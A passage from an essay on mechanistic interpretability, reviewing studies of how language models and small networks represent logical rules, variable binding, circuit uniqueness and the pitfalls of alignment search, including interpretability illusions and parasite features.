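| Looks up the facts | about 60% on the sentence with the right fact | 17% |
| Picks the answer | about 80% on the right variable | −111% |

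The experiment supports a claim about variables, since the model seems to represent which rule the question concerns in one state and which fact settles the question in a later one. Hong and colleagues also tested each group of heads separately. For instance, when they used activations from a prompt with the two rules in the opposite order, the heads that find the rule had the strongest effects.

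The experiment provides less evidence about "or". All the problems for Gemma-2-9B contained that word, so the model could have found the relevant rule and then picked whichever of its facts was true, without having any state for "or". Gemma-2-27B also had to solve problems with "and", where the proof should start with the false fact. The researchers found further heads in this model that put much of their weight on the words "and" and "or". These heads strongly affected the answer when the researchers exchanged one word for the other. That is better evidence of a state for a logical word, although the researchers only partially analyzed the larger model because of the computing power required.

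Hong and colleagues also trained small three-layer transformers on the same task. These were almost perfectly accurate, but they didn't divide the work between components as the larger models did. The same components processed the facts and wrote the proof, and a partial answer was already present in the second layer. The larger models did little with the rules and facts until they reached the question. Two networks can therefore solve the same problems with different intermediate variables, and the one whose components have more clearly separated roles may be less accurate.

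In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) report that language models complete syllogisms in three steps. The models first tend to repeat the first premise, then suppress the term that the two premises share, and finally use attention heads to move the correct term to the output. Given "All A are B; all B are C; so all A are", the first step favours B, the second removes it, and C is left. The researchers found that the same mechanism was necessary for syllogisms about everyday subjects.

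These steps lead to the right word, but none of them obviously corresponds to "all". A model that worked only in this way might also complete "Some A are B; some B are C; so some A are" with C, which is an invalid inference. So there is evidence of intermediate steps, but showing that any of them is a logical step would take further tests with different quantifiers.

### Eleven rules and a missing operation

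Hong and colleagues studied only rules with "implies", so Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) extended the work to eleven kinds of propositional rule in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The rules include De Morgan's laws, which relate "not both" to "not the one or not the other". In a typical problem, A is true, B is false and C = (¬A or ¬B), and the model has to find the value of C. In about half the problems, it has to work out the value of another variable first. The model has to answer immediately, so the results don't show how it would reason if it could write out its steps.

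Each pair of problems differs in a single fact that reverses the answer. When the facts came at the beginning of the prompt, the four models performed as follows.

| Model | Correct answers | Both problems of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 38.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.1% | 35.1% |

Guessing would get half the answers right, and both problems in a pair right a quarter of the time. Llama and Mistral don't do much better, so even the claim that they compute the right function is weakly supported. Chen and colleagues examined only pairs in which a model had solved both problems. Their account of Llama and Mistral therefore covers a minority of the problems, and some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses.

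To find out when a model uses each part of a problem, they replaced the activations for that part with an average, one layer at a time. Replacing the facts did the most damage in early layers, replacing the expression in middle layers, and replacing the question in late ones. They also copied activations from one problem of a pair into the other. The effects were largest at the positions that complete a part of the problem, such as the word "true" at the end of a fact or the last symbol of the expression.

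The three stages stayed in the same order when the expression came before the facts. The researchers conclude that the order is a property of the model and not of the prompt's layout. That is reasonable for the order across layers, but the positions where the stages occur must be different. In these models, no position can receive information from a later one. If the facts come after the expression, the last symbol of the expression can't hold its truth value, so the model has to work out that value at another position.

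Chen and colleagues also sorted attention heads into three roles. *Splitting* heads mark the boundaries between parts of the problem, *transmission* heads collect information at the end of a part, and *fact-retrieval* heads retrieve the facts' truth values. If the classification is right, removing heads with one of these roles should do more harm than removing other heads.

The division of heads into roles has good support only in Qwen3, one of the three model families tested. In Qwen3-14B, removing 64 fact-retrieval heads reduced the difference between the probabilities of the right and the wrong answer by 0.74. The reduction was 0.72 for transmission heads and 0.39 for splitting heads, while removing 64 heads without a role slightly increased the difference. Llama's accuracy fell from about 60% to about 55% when the researchers removed eight heads, more or less regardless of their role,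 and removing more made little further difference. Mistral's accuracy could drop from over 99% to below 50% when they removed eight heads, but Mistral also did badly when they removed heads without a role.

A bigger gap in the evidence, even for Qwen3, is that the experiments don't identify a state for ¬A or test whether the model computes ¬A at all. To work out ¬A or ¬B step by step, a network needs states for the values of ¬A and ¬B and something that combines them. The experiments locate the truth values of the inputs A and B and show roughly where information about the whole expression collects. Chen and colleagues also leave open whether the MLP in each transformer layer, which processes every position separately, carries out the logical operations. The study therefore supports a claim about the function, at least for Qwen3, and a claim about variables that hold and transport facts,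 but not yet a claim about variables for the connectives.

### Following a chain of assignments

Logic also requires variables in another sense. In ∀x(Fx → Gx), every occurrence of x has to stand for the same thing. Critics of neural networks as models of the mind have often argued that these networks lack a related ability, which is to remember which value belongs to which name.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights to follow chains of names. The network reads a program of sixteen assignments and must give the value of the variable named on a final line. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8. Reaching the number takes one to four steps, and the remaining lines contain other chains that the network has to ignore. After training on 450,000 programs,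 the network gave the right answer for more than 99.9% of new ones.

The researchers recorded how the network reached this level. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it relied mainly on the numbers in the first two lines, which often works because long chains tend to start near the top. Much later, it rose to 99% on chains of every length, as we would expect if the network had learned to follow them.

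To test this, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 8 to 3. They then used interchange interventions to copy activations from the run on the altered program into the run on the original, at one position in one layer at a time. If the answer changes to 3, that position carried the number in that layer. A network that follows the chain should first carry the number at the 8, then at the "b" in "q = b", then at the "q" in "z = q", and finally in the last line.

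The number traveled along the chain in many programs, but not in all. When it stood in the first line and the chain had two or more steps, it went straight to the last line, and it did so in the network's first layer. The network had evidently kept its early shortcut and learned to override it when necessary. In programs with four steps, the signal disappeared after the second link of the chain, although the network still got the answer right. The information may have been spread across several positions by then, so replacing one of them wasn't enough, but we can't tell from this experiment.

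So the claim about the function holds for every kind of program, but the claim about variables holds for only some kinds and is false or unproven for the others.

There is also some evidence for an operation that applies repeatedly to different contents, which is one ingredient of a sentence-like format. One attention head in the eighth layer contributed to both the second and the third step of a chain, and Davies looked for this kind of common cause. The first step, however, relied mainly on two other heads. The network also copied numbers between positions in a text whose layout already showed the chain, so it didn't need internal states with a structure of their own.

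### Learning rules from examples

Other evidence about logical structure comes from behaviour. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models an experiment that other researchers had designed for people. The learner sees small sets of objects that vary in size, colour and shape, and has to work out which are "wudsy". The rule might be "blue or small, but not both" or "the only medium-sized object in its set". Of the 112 rules, 34 can be expressed with words like "and", "or" and "not", and the other 78 also need quantifiers.

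Learners label the objects in a set, receive the correct labels and go on to the next set. The table gives their accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, after they have had the most practice. The symbolic model in the last row takes formulas built from a given stock of logical words and computes how probable each one is, based on the examples.

| Learner | Rules without quantifiers | Rules with quantifiers |
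|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| Symbolic model | 99.4% | 88.1% |

Loo and colleagues conclude from four experiments that language models fit human behaviour at least as well as symbolic models of this kind, which had been the best available. They add that the language models make different predictions about which rules people infer, and so probably don't just implement the symbolic model's procedure. If that is right, good performance on logical rules doesn't require a built-in stock of logical words. But the experiments compare answers and how easily learners acquire each rule, so they are direct evidence only about the function.

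In a second experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4 to state its rule before it labelled each new set. When there were no quantifiers, its labels matched its stated rule 96.3% of the time. By the end it had found a rule equivalent to the correct one in 44.1% of these cases, compared with 82.4% for the symbolic model. It found none of the correct rules with quantifiers, while the symbolic model found 22.7% of them. GPT-4 tended to list combinations of features instead. For "circle or blue, but not both", it proposed circles that were either large and green or medium and yellow, a rule that fitted only 71% of the examples.

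Loo and colleagues treat the agreement between labels and stated rules as evidence that both come from the same internal representation. However, GPT-4 wrote the rule before it chose the labels, so it could have just applied the written rule. The agreement doesn't show how GPT-4 chose labels in the first experiment, where it stated no rule and was more accurate.

GPT-4 proposed "triangle or rectangle" for "not a circle", which is equivalent as long as the only shapes are circles, triangles and rectangles. A test with a new shape, such as a star, would help show which rule GPT-4 uses, but it wouldn't show that GPT-4 has a state for "not".

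### Whether language models only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues reach a much more sceptical conclusion without new experiments. They argue that if language models think at all, they only associate. Their argument depends on how a step from one thought to another can be changed. Someone who was sick after eating a certain fish may feel ill whenever they smell it, even once they know the fish didn't cause the sickness. An association like this weakens if the smell keeps occurring without the sickness (*extinction*) or if something pleasant accompanies it (*counterconditioning*), but evidence doesn't break it.

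1. If we can directly change a step between thoughts only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by giving reasons, it is probably associative.
2. We can directly change the steps that language models make only in those two ways.

So those steps are probably associative. To support the second premise, Gottlieb and colleagues review the ways of changing a model's behaviour. Further training on ordinary text is like extinction. A model that always continues "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after training on enough sentences in which other words follow "sleep". Training on people's ratings is like counterconditioning, because it attaches a good or bad value to an answer. Adjusting how randomly a model chooses its words isn't aimed at any particular step.

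They argue that giving the model reasons in conversation is not an exception, though it seems an obvious one. On their account, a reason can only influence a thinker who believes it, a model's beliefs would have to be stored in its weights, and conversation leaves the weights unchanged.

This reply seems too hasty, because Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgments as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs, and a model could hold a passing judgment in its activations. When Hong and colleagues changed which facts were true in a prompt, the change affected the answer mainly through the heads that look up facts. This shows that new information can change the answer in an orderly way while the weights stay the same, but it doesn't prove that the model believed the facts or was moved by reasons.

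The first premise also has a problem, because we may learn little about how a process works from how a network acquired it. Wu and colleagues trained their transformer only by adjusting its weights to reduce errors, which Gottlieb and colleagues would classify as conditioning. The trained network looks up names in new programs and, in many cases, passes the value along the chain. We could call this association, but the term would then cover much of what people wanted from rules.

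The argument is about format, and a network could have intermediate variables but still lack steps that depend on sentence-like structure. The sceptics have a stronger case on this narrower point, because none of these experiments shows a general rule for "if" or "or" that works whatever the sentences are about. Gottlieb and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper as evidence that transformers don't use variable binding. The network that follows chains of assignments seems to be a counterexample, though it is small and learned only that task.

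## Several logical structures for one network

An experiment can show that a network has the intermediate variables of one algorithm without ruling out that other algorithms would pass the same test. If several algorithms match a network equally well, its logical structure may seem to be the researcher's choice, just as logical form seems to be the logician's choice when a sentence has many adequate formulas. Whether the network's structure really is the researcher's choice depends on how the algorithms differ.

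### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual standards for explaining a network rule out all but one explanation. The researchers trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR ("A or B, but not both") and kept them small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation.

Some researchers explain a network by first finding a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers without the rest, and then working out what its units compute. Others start with an algorithm, look for units that play the roles of its variables, and check the match with interchange interventions.

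Both searches found far more than one explanation. One XOR network contained 85 circuits that made no errors, and each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving roughly 45,000 explanations. The algorithm-first search found 159 perfect matches that used no superfluous units.

These totals measure different things. Starting from a circuit fixes the units but not the gates, and an interpretation can succeed without anyone intervening on a gate. Starting from an algorithm does the reverse. This second test is harder because it involves interventions, but it covers only algorithms that somebody has thought of.

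The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues also found more than one explanation in networks trained on several functions at once and in a network that recognises handwritten digits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a later study of small Boolean networks, reports that wider layers contain many more equivalent circuits. Training methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

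### The same structure in several places

Some of these explanations give different locations for the same computation. This also happens with explanations of language models. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Copying the activations of twelve selected neurons from a question about the first step usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "France".

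Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. For some questions, the whole group changed the model's preferred answer. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 of these cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less sure after seeing some of the data.

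Two different groups of four neurons can each be enough for the intermediate step, so we can't say that either group is *the* place where the model stores it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such cases. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with the size of a model that very different sets of connections will produce almost the same output. The small differences in output don't change the model's answer if it scores clearly above the alternatives.

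But some circuits are unique by a given standard. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The models had the same design as GPT-2 small, an early language model, and differed only in their random starting point. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of attention heads was enough to carry the answer. With a stricter threshold for "enough", some of the models needed three heads.

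### Refinements, recodings and conflicts

When two algorithms make different claims about *what* a network computes, one may refine the other, they may be recodings of each other, or they may conflict.

In the hand-built network for (a↔b)↔(c↔d), two units together held the result of a↔b. A refinement of this algorithm gives each unit its own variable, "only *a* is a diamond" and "only *b* is a diamond", and counts the shapes as different if either is true. A network that implements the finer algorithm also implements the coarser one, so both descriptions are correct. The finer algorithm also helps us improve our translation for the coarser one, which counted the shapes as matching whenever the two units were equal and failed when we forced both to 1. If we count them as matching only when both units are 0, the coarser algorithm is correct in the forced state too.

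A small XOR network can illustrate recodings. It has two hidden units, s = a + b and t = max(0, a + b − 1). Its output is s − 2t, and we count anything above 0.5 as "true".

| a, b | s | t | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | false |

If we read s as "A or B" (true when s is 1 or 2) and t as "A and B", the network computes (A∨B)∧¬(A∧B). We could equally read s as "neither A nor B" (true when s is 0), which gives ¬(¬(A∨B)∨(A∧B)). De Morgan's laws turn this formula into the first one. Méloux and colleagues list two XOR formulas that are related in this way and describe the same neurons.

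The two readings group the activations of s identically and predict the same result for every intervention. They differ only in which group we call "true" by convention. The discovery view can accept this, but it must then concede that there is no fact about how many negations this network computes, since the first formula contains one "not" and the second contains two. The division of the network's states into two groups and the effects of each group are still properties of the network itself.

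Conflicting algorithms can also describe the network. Suppose two researchers both read s as "A or B" and t as "A and B", but one says the last step is "s and not t" and the other says it is "s or t, but not both". Both algorithms get all four answers right, because they differ only when s is false and t is true. No input produces that combination, since "A or B" is true whenever "A and B" is.

An interchange intervention can set s to 0 while t stays at 1. We run the network on 1, 1 and replace s with its value on 0, 0. The output is then −2, which counts as "false". The first researcher predicted this, but the second predicted "true". Anyone who compares the gates only on real inputs would count both algorithms as perfect explanations, though the second is wrong.

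We can apply the same test to the more puzzling readings that Méloux and colleagues report. One of their neurons can be read as "if A then B", "not A" or "neither A nor B". These agree when B is false and disagree when B is true. To find out which distinction the rest of the network uses, we would have to change the neuron's activation and observe the units that receive it. We can therefore learn little about the discovery view from a total such as 45,000 until we know how many of the explanations conflict and how many of the conflicting ones survive intervention.

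Some descriptions still conflict. If arbitrary one-to-one translations are allowed, the circuit that never compares the faces could also be described as comparing them. This kind of conflict threatens the discovery view, because the two descriptions disagree about a step and no permitted test can show which is correct.

### Which recodings preserve the variables

Renaming "or" as "neither" seems harmless, but the recoding that introduces a comparison of faces does not. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves a theorem that helps separate the two cases. The paper treats a network's activations as a list of coordinates divided into blocks, one for each variable of a high-level algorithm.

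Blocks matter because learning methods often can't recover anything finer. Under suitable assumptions, *block identifiability* guarantees that a method will find the right groups of coordinates, but leaves the coordinates inside each group undetermined. Two training runs might store an object's position in the same block, one as distances north and east and the other as a distance and an angle. For such a change to preserve the match with an algorithm, Zaghw and colleagues require that each variable still has its own block, and that setting the variable still means setting its block to a fixed value.

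A recoding is guaranteed to preserve this for every algorithm matched to the blocks if and only if it recodes each block separately and then, optionally, rearranges the coordinates. We also have to update the record of which block belongs to which variable. Swapping "or" for "neither" meets this condition because it only affects the block for s.

Their example of a failure has two variables, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The new coordinates are

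y₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, y₂ = x₂,

where ⊕ is XOR. To recover x₁ we now need both coordinates, as x₁ = y₁ ⊕ y₂. Setting x₁ to 0 means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, whatever it happens to be, so it is no longer a matter of setting one coordinate to a fixed value. The recoding that gave our circuit a comparison of faces mixes its variables in much the same way, because ↔ is just XOR with the answers reversed.

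This doesn't settle which description is the circuit's own. If we had started with the recoded variables, the original ones would have been the mixture. The theorem assumes that someone has already chosen the blocks, and we still need a criterion for choosing them, such as which information the next layer can pick out with a weighted sum.

It also concerns a guarantee for all algorithms at once, so a mixture may still preserve a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm's variables are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄. Replacing x₁ with x₁ ⊕ x₃ and x₂ with x₂ ⊕ x₃ mixes the blocks, but x₃ appears twice in the first variable and cancels, so both variables are unchanged.

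The other assumptions are strict, requiring a deterministic system, an exact match with the algorithm, and interventions that always set whole blocks. Zaghw and colleagues tested whether the idea holds approximately in autoencoders, networks that encode their input and then reconstruct it. They trained a reference network and ten others on artificial data with two known concepts, then kept the five that reconstructed the data accurately, including the reference. After matching the blocks, they could translate a change of one concept in the reference network into a change in each of the other four. The errors were at most 1.2% of the variation in the data, not much more than the maximum of 0.8% for plain reconstruction. The experiment supports the theorem's use in a favourable case, where the researchers designed the networks to have two blocks and used labelled examples to match the blocks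 to the concepts.

### Choosing by purpose or testing harder

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation. If an explanation lets us predict and control a network, we could accept it and choose between it and its competitors according to our purpose. This is sensible when one explanation refines another. Someone who wants to change whether the shapes count as matching can ignore the two separate units, but someone repairing one of them can't.

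Purposes help less when two analyses conflict. One of the two researchers who disagreed about the last step of the XOR network will predict the wrong result when s is false and t is true. That researcher's algorithm is wrong even if a person who never intervenes on the network may not care.

So we might instead demand stricter tests. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. It says that people who patch activations often assume that the parts they target account for all the causal pathways, and that patching doesn't activate a dormant circuit.

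Suppose the left half of a network computes (a↔b)↔(c↔d), the right half computes (a↔c)↔(b↔d), and the network answers "yes" if at least one half does. If we remove either half, the other still gets all sixteen inputs right, so a circuit-first search would find two perfect circuits with conflicting formulas. But if we leave the network whole and change only the left half's value for a↔b, the network's answer won't change from "yes" to "no", because the right half still gives "yes". Neither formula alone describes the intact network. The correct algorithm includes both halves, which resolves the conflict.

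The choice of intervention matters as well. In another experiment, Yavuz set twelve neurons to zero while Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Setting twelve random neurons to zero made no difference. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so the model needed these neurons but got no information from them about which city was the answer. Unlike an interchange intervention, setting neurons to zero does not exclude this possibility.

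Stricter tests reduce the number of explanations, but a condition we add only to leave one explanation gives us no reason to believe that explanation. We need to justify the condition by how the network works or by a prediction it lets us check.

### What equivalent explanations share

We could also take what the successful explanations share as the result. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that we don't need to assume one true model behind the data to ask whether different methods arrive at equivalent representations.

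Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which a sequence such as "A B C D" is followed later by "A B C", and the model has to produce "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. Within the same model, circuits for common and rare words had different connections, which might suggest that the model copies rare words differently from common ones.

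However, the connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the word groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. Their failure to find such a difference in the Pythia models is therefore some evidence that there isn't one, though their method couldn't detect differences inside a component.

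This approach works well when the circuits share a core, but it wouldn't help with Yavuz's groups of neurons, which have no neuron in common. At most, those groups play the same role, and to compare roles we need a definition of when two algorithms are the same.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two De Morgan versions of XOR are equivalent, but a coarse algorithm and its refinement are not, because a network can compute a↔b without a separate unit for "only *a*".

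We can't list every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. Their method doesn't require knowing what the algorithms are.

1. They take two networks that do the same task and find the components of each that don't matter for it.
2. By altering those components, they make variants of each network that should still use the original algorithm.
3. They measure how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into another's, in both directions.
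4. They check whether two variants of one network are closer to each other than to a variant of the other network.

If the two networks use the same algorithm, relatives should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If relatives are always closer, the score is 0.

To test the method on known algorithms, they wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They turned each program into a transformer and made a hundred variants of each transformer. Pairs of networks with the same program got high scores. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflects degrees of similarity as well as strict equivalence.

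They then used the task with John and Mary, for which earlier studies had found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. The average score was 0.13 between models from different families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. These scores agree with the earlier findings, but models in the same family also share training data, which could itself make their activations alike. The test with six programs is better evidence because the researchers knew the algorithms.

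Multiple circuits are also a problem for the second step. Sun and Toneva altered components that earlier studies had left out of the circuit, but a component outside one circuit may belong to another that works just as well. Their mathematical guarantees assume that the two networks give similar outputs, that linear functions capture the important structure of the activations, and that small changes in a circuit cause only small changes in the activations. We also have to choose the level of detail in advance, because if we accept an algorithm with no intermediate steps and allow any translation, every network that gives the right answers implements it.

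### Formulas for sentences and algorithms for networks

If a network's answers were our only evidence about it, we would be like a logician with two formulas that yield the same inferences. In an extreme example, He and colleagues construct two noisy networks, one whose units affect each other in loops and one whose units form a simple chain. At the moment they respond, both networks give every possible output with exactly the same probability for each input, so we could not tell them apart by only setting the input and reading the output, however many trials we ran.

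Recording one unit inside the network makes the odds 20 to 1 in favour of the right description after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. But in a related network with two hidden (unrecorded) units, we can work out only the product of their reliabilities from recordings of the other units, however long we watch. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 would look the same as 0.64 and 0.5. Setting one of the hidden units by hand removes the ambiguity.

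A sentence has no internal state that we can set to a new value in this way. Replacing a word gives us a different sentence, whose inferences were already part of the evidence. The argument from many formalizations therefore doesn't apply to networks without changes.

The analogy holds better for the choice of allowed translations, which resembles the choice of a logical system. A flexible enough alignment map may produce a match that depends little on the network.

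## Whether the search method creates the structure it reports

Distributed alignment search trains an alignment map to match a network to an algorithm as closely as possible, so a high score may reflect what the map has learned rather than what the network does. Allowing more powerful maps increases this risk. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies the extreme case, in which the map can be any one-to-one function.

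### A theorem about unrestricted maps

They proved that every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, given five assumptions.

1. We could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would make the rest of the network give that answer, without a tie.
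4. The network is big enough to have a separate unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

The matching-pairs task illustrates the proof. Suppose a network computes (a↔b)↔(c↔d), and we want to "show" that it implements the rival formula (a↔c)↔(b↔d). We look at a layer with two units.

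1. We number the sixteen inputs by reading them as binary numbers, so "yes, no, yes, no" (1010) is 10 and "yes, yes, yes, yes" (1111) is 15.
2. We define a map that turns the activations on input number n into the coordinates (n, n). This is possible because every input has its own activations. We assign the first coordinate to the variable a↔c and keep the second as a spare.
3. To give input 10 the value that a↔c has on input 15, we copy the first coordinate and get (15, 10). No input produces this pair, so we are still free to choose which activations it stands for.
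4. The rival formula predicts "yes", because *a* matches *c* on both inputs. We therefore choose activations that make the rest of the network answer "yes".
5. We fill in the other 239 mixed pairs the same way, with different activations for each. We won't run out, because infinitely many activations lead to each answer.

Every swap now has the effect the rival formula predicts. To confirm (a↔b)↔(c↔d) instead, we would have chosen activations for "no" in step 4, and that map would have worked just as well. This method works for any network that distinguishes its inputs and can give both answers, because we worked out the effect of each swap ourselves and stored it in the map.

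Unlike Putnam's labels for the rock, this map correctly predicts how the network would respond to each interchange intervention. Requiring the right behaviour in cases that don't normally occur is therefore not enough to exclude the map.

The second assumption is the easiest to violate. Our hand-built network has the same hidden activations on "yes, yes, yes, yes" and "yes, yes, no, no", so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the rival formula remains excluded. But we can't assume that other networks will also give different inputs the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives every input different activations. They also found no two inputs with the same activations in the small trained networks they examined.

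The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Building it requires complete information about the network and the algorithm, and the paper compares the result to extreme overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data. The theorem doesn't show that a search program could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that the map would work on new inputs.

### Networks that have learned nothing

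Sutter and colleagues tested what a program can learn in practice by repeating the original search for the two comparisons in a small network trained on the matching-pairs task. With linear maps, they found the comparisons much less reliably in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but with non-linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy was almost perfect in all three layers. Someone who used only linear maps might conclude that the network no longer has the comparisons by the third layer, but this conclusion depends on the choice of map.

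They then ran the search on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task. The most complex maps still reached over 80% in the first layer, compared with 50% for guessing between two equally common answers.

Their second experiment used Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete passages like the one about John and Mary by supplying the other person's name. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learn this task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes. After training, the match was worse for the two small models.

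These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained network preserves information about the passage, and each name can be produced by some setting of its middle-layer activations. A powerful map can therefore learn the task in the network's place, by computing the right name from this information and setting the activations to produce it.

However, an untrained model doesn't implement the algorithm by the definition we have been using, even if it scores 100%. If the base and the source are the same passage, the swap changes nothing, and undoing the map restores the original activations. The model then gives its usual answer, which is often wrong, while the algorithm's answer is right. Adding such cases to the test would exclude networks that can't do the task. But the theorem describes networks that can do it, and for those the added cases wouldn't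 exclude a wrong algorithm.

The search also failed in one case, when Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm for matching pairs. The algorithm's only variable is a copy of the first item, from which it computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the network does preserve the identity of the first item, so Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited capacity of their maps. A low score, too, may therefore reflect the search method more than the network.

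### Restricting the map

We can respond to these results by allowing only simple maps. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model only began to master the task after about 3,000 steps. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training. A linear map came close to perfect only once the model had finished training, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

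This makes the linear result seem informative about the model. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also point out that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task too.

Some independent evidence supports using linear maps. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores one of an algorithm's variables in a form that only a non-linear map can reveal. A network trained on the board game Othello had seemed to represent the board non-linearly, but researchers later found a linear representation. Still, allowing only linear maps would hide real structure in the small networks that repeat sequences of symbols.

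We could instead allow complex maps but count their complexity against them. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models that learn to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking how well the same probe could learn arbitrary labels. In 2020 Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring the length of the description a probe needs. Their measure includes the translation in the description, as we did with Dennett's named pictures.

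Neither proposal specifies how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity, and Sutter and colleagues say the debate about probes never settled this. We can still reject the worst cases, such as our map for the rival formula, which needed 240 separately chosen entries when a complete table of the network's answers has only sixteen.

Another control is to run the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If the score is the same, it can't be evidence of anything the network learned. The eight-layer maps for Pythia fail this test, and the linear maps pass it. But a trained network contains many orderly features that an untrained one lacks, and some of them are unrelated. If a map can connect two unrelated features, this test may not reveal the mistake.

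### Directions that do nothing

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described a problem of this kind in 2024 that affects even rotations. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trace it to two directions in activation space. One distinguishes the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other would affect the output but is dormant, meaning that it has the same value on every ordinary input.

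Suppose two numbers, d and z, describe the network's state. On ordinary inputs, d is −1 or 1 and z is always 0. The rest of the network ignores d, but would change its answer if z became 1. We use the coordinates d + z and z − d, which rotate the original axes by 45 degrees and change their scale.

| | d | z | d + z | z − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Source | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
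| Base with d + z from the source | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The swap raises z to 1 and changes the answer, although d still does nothing and z was the same on both inputs. The result wrongly suggests that we have found a variable that both distinguishes the two inputs and controls the output. Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions.

In a reply published the same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote both papers, argued that an intervention isn't misleading just because it changes something the later layers ignore. For example, a network might store a feature as (−1, −1) or (1, 1), while its next layer responds only to the second number. It is reasonable to intervene along the diagonal because the network stores the feature there, even though the next layer ignores the change to the first number.

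The reply shows that an idle component doesn't prove an illusion. But in the second example, the number that affects the output already varies with the feature on ordinary inputs, while in the first, z doesn't vary until we intervene. The network in the first example therefore can't be using z to transmit the difference between the inputs. We can check whether a number varies on ordinary inputs by recording the activations before we intervene.

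### Making gender control the verb

That check isn't always enough, because the network may use the second direction for another purpose. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. A map finds one if it links a direction that distinguishes the inputs to a direction that steers the output, even though the two are causally independent in the network.

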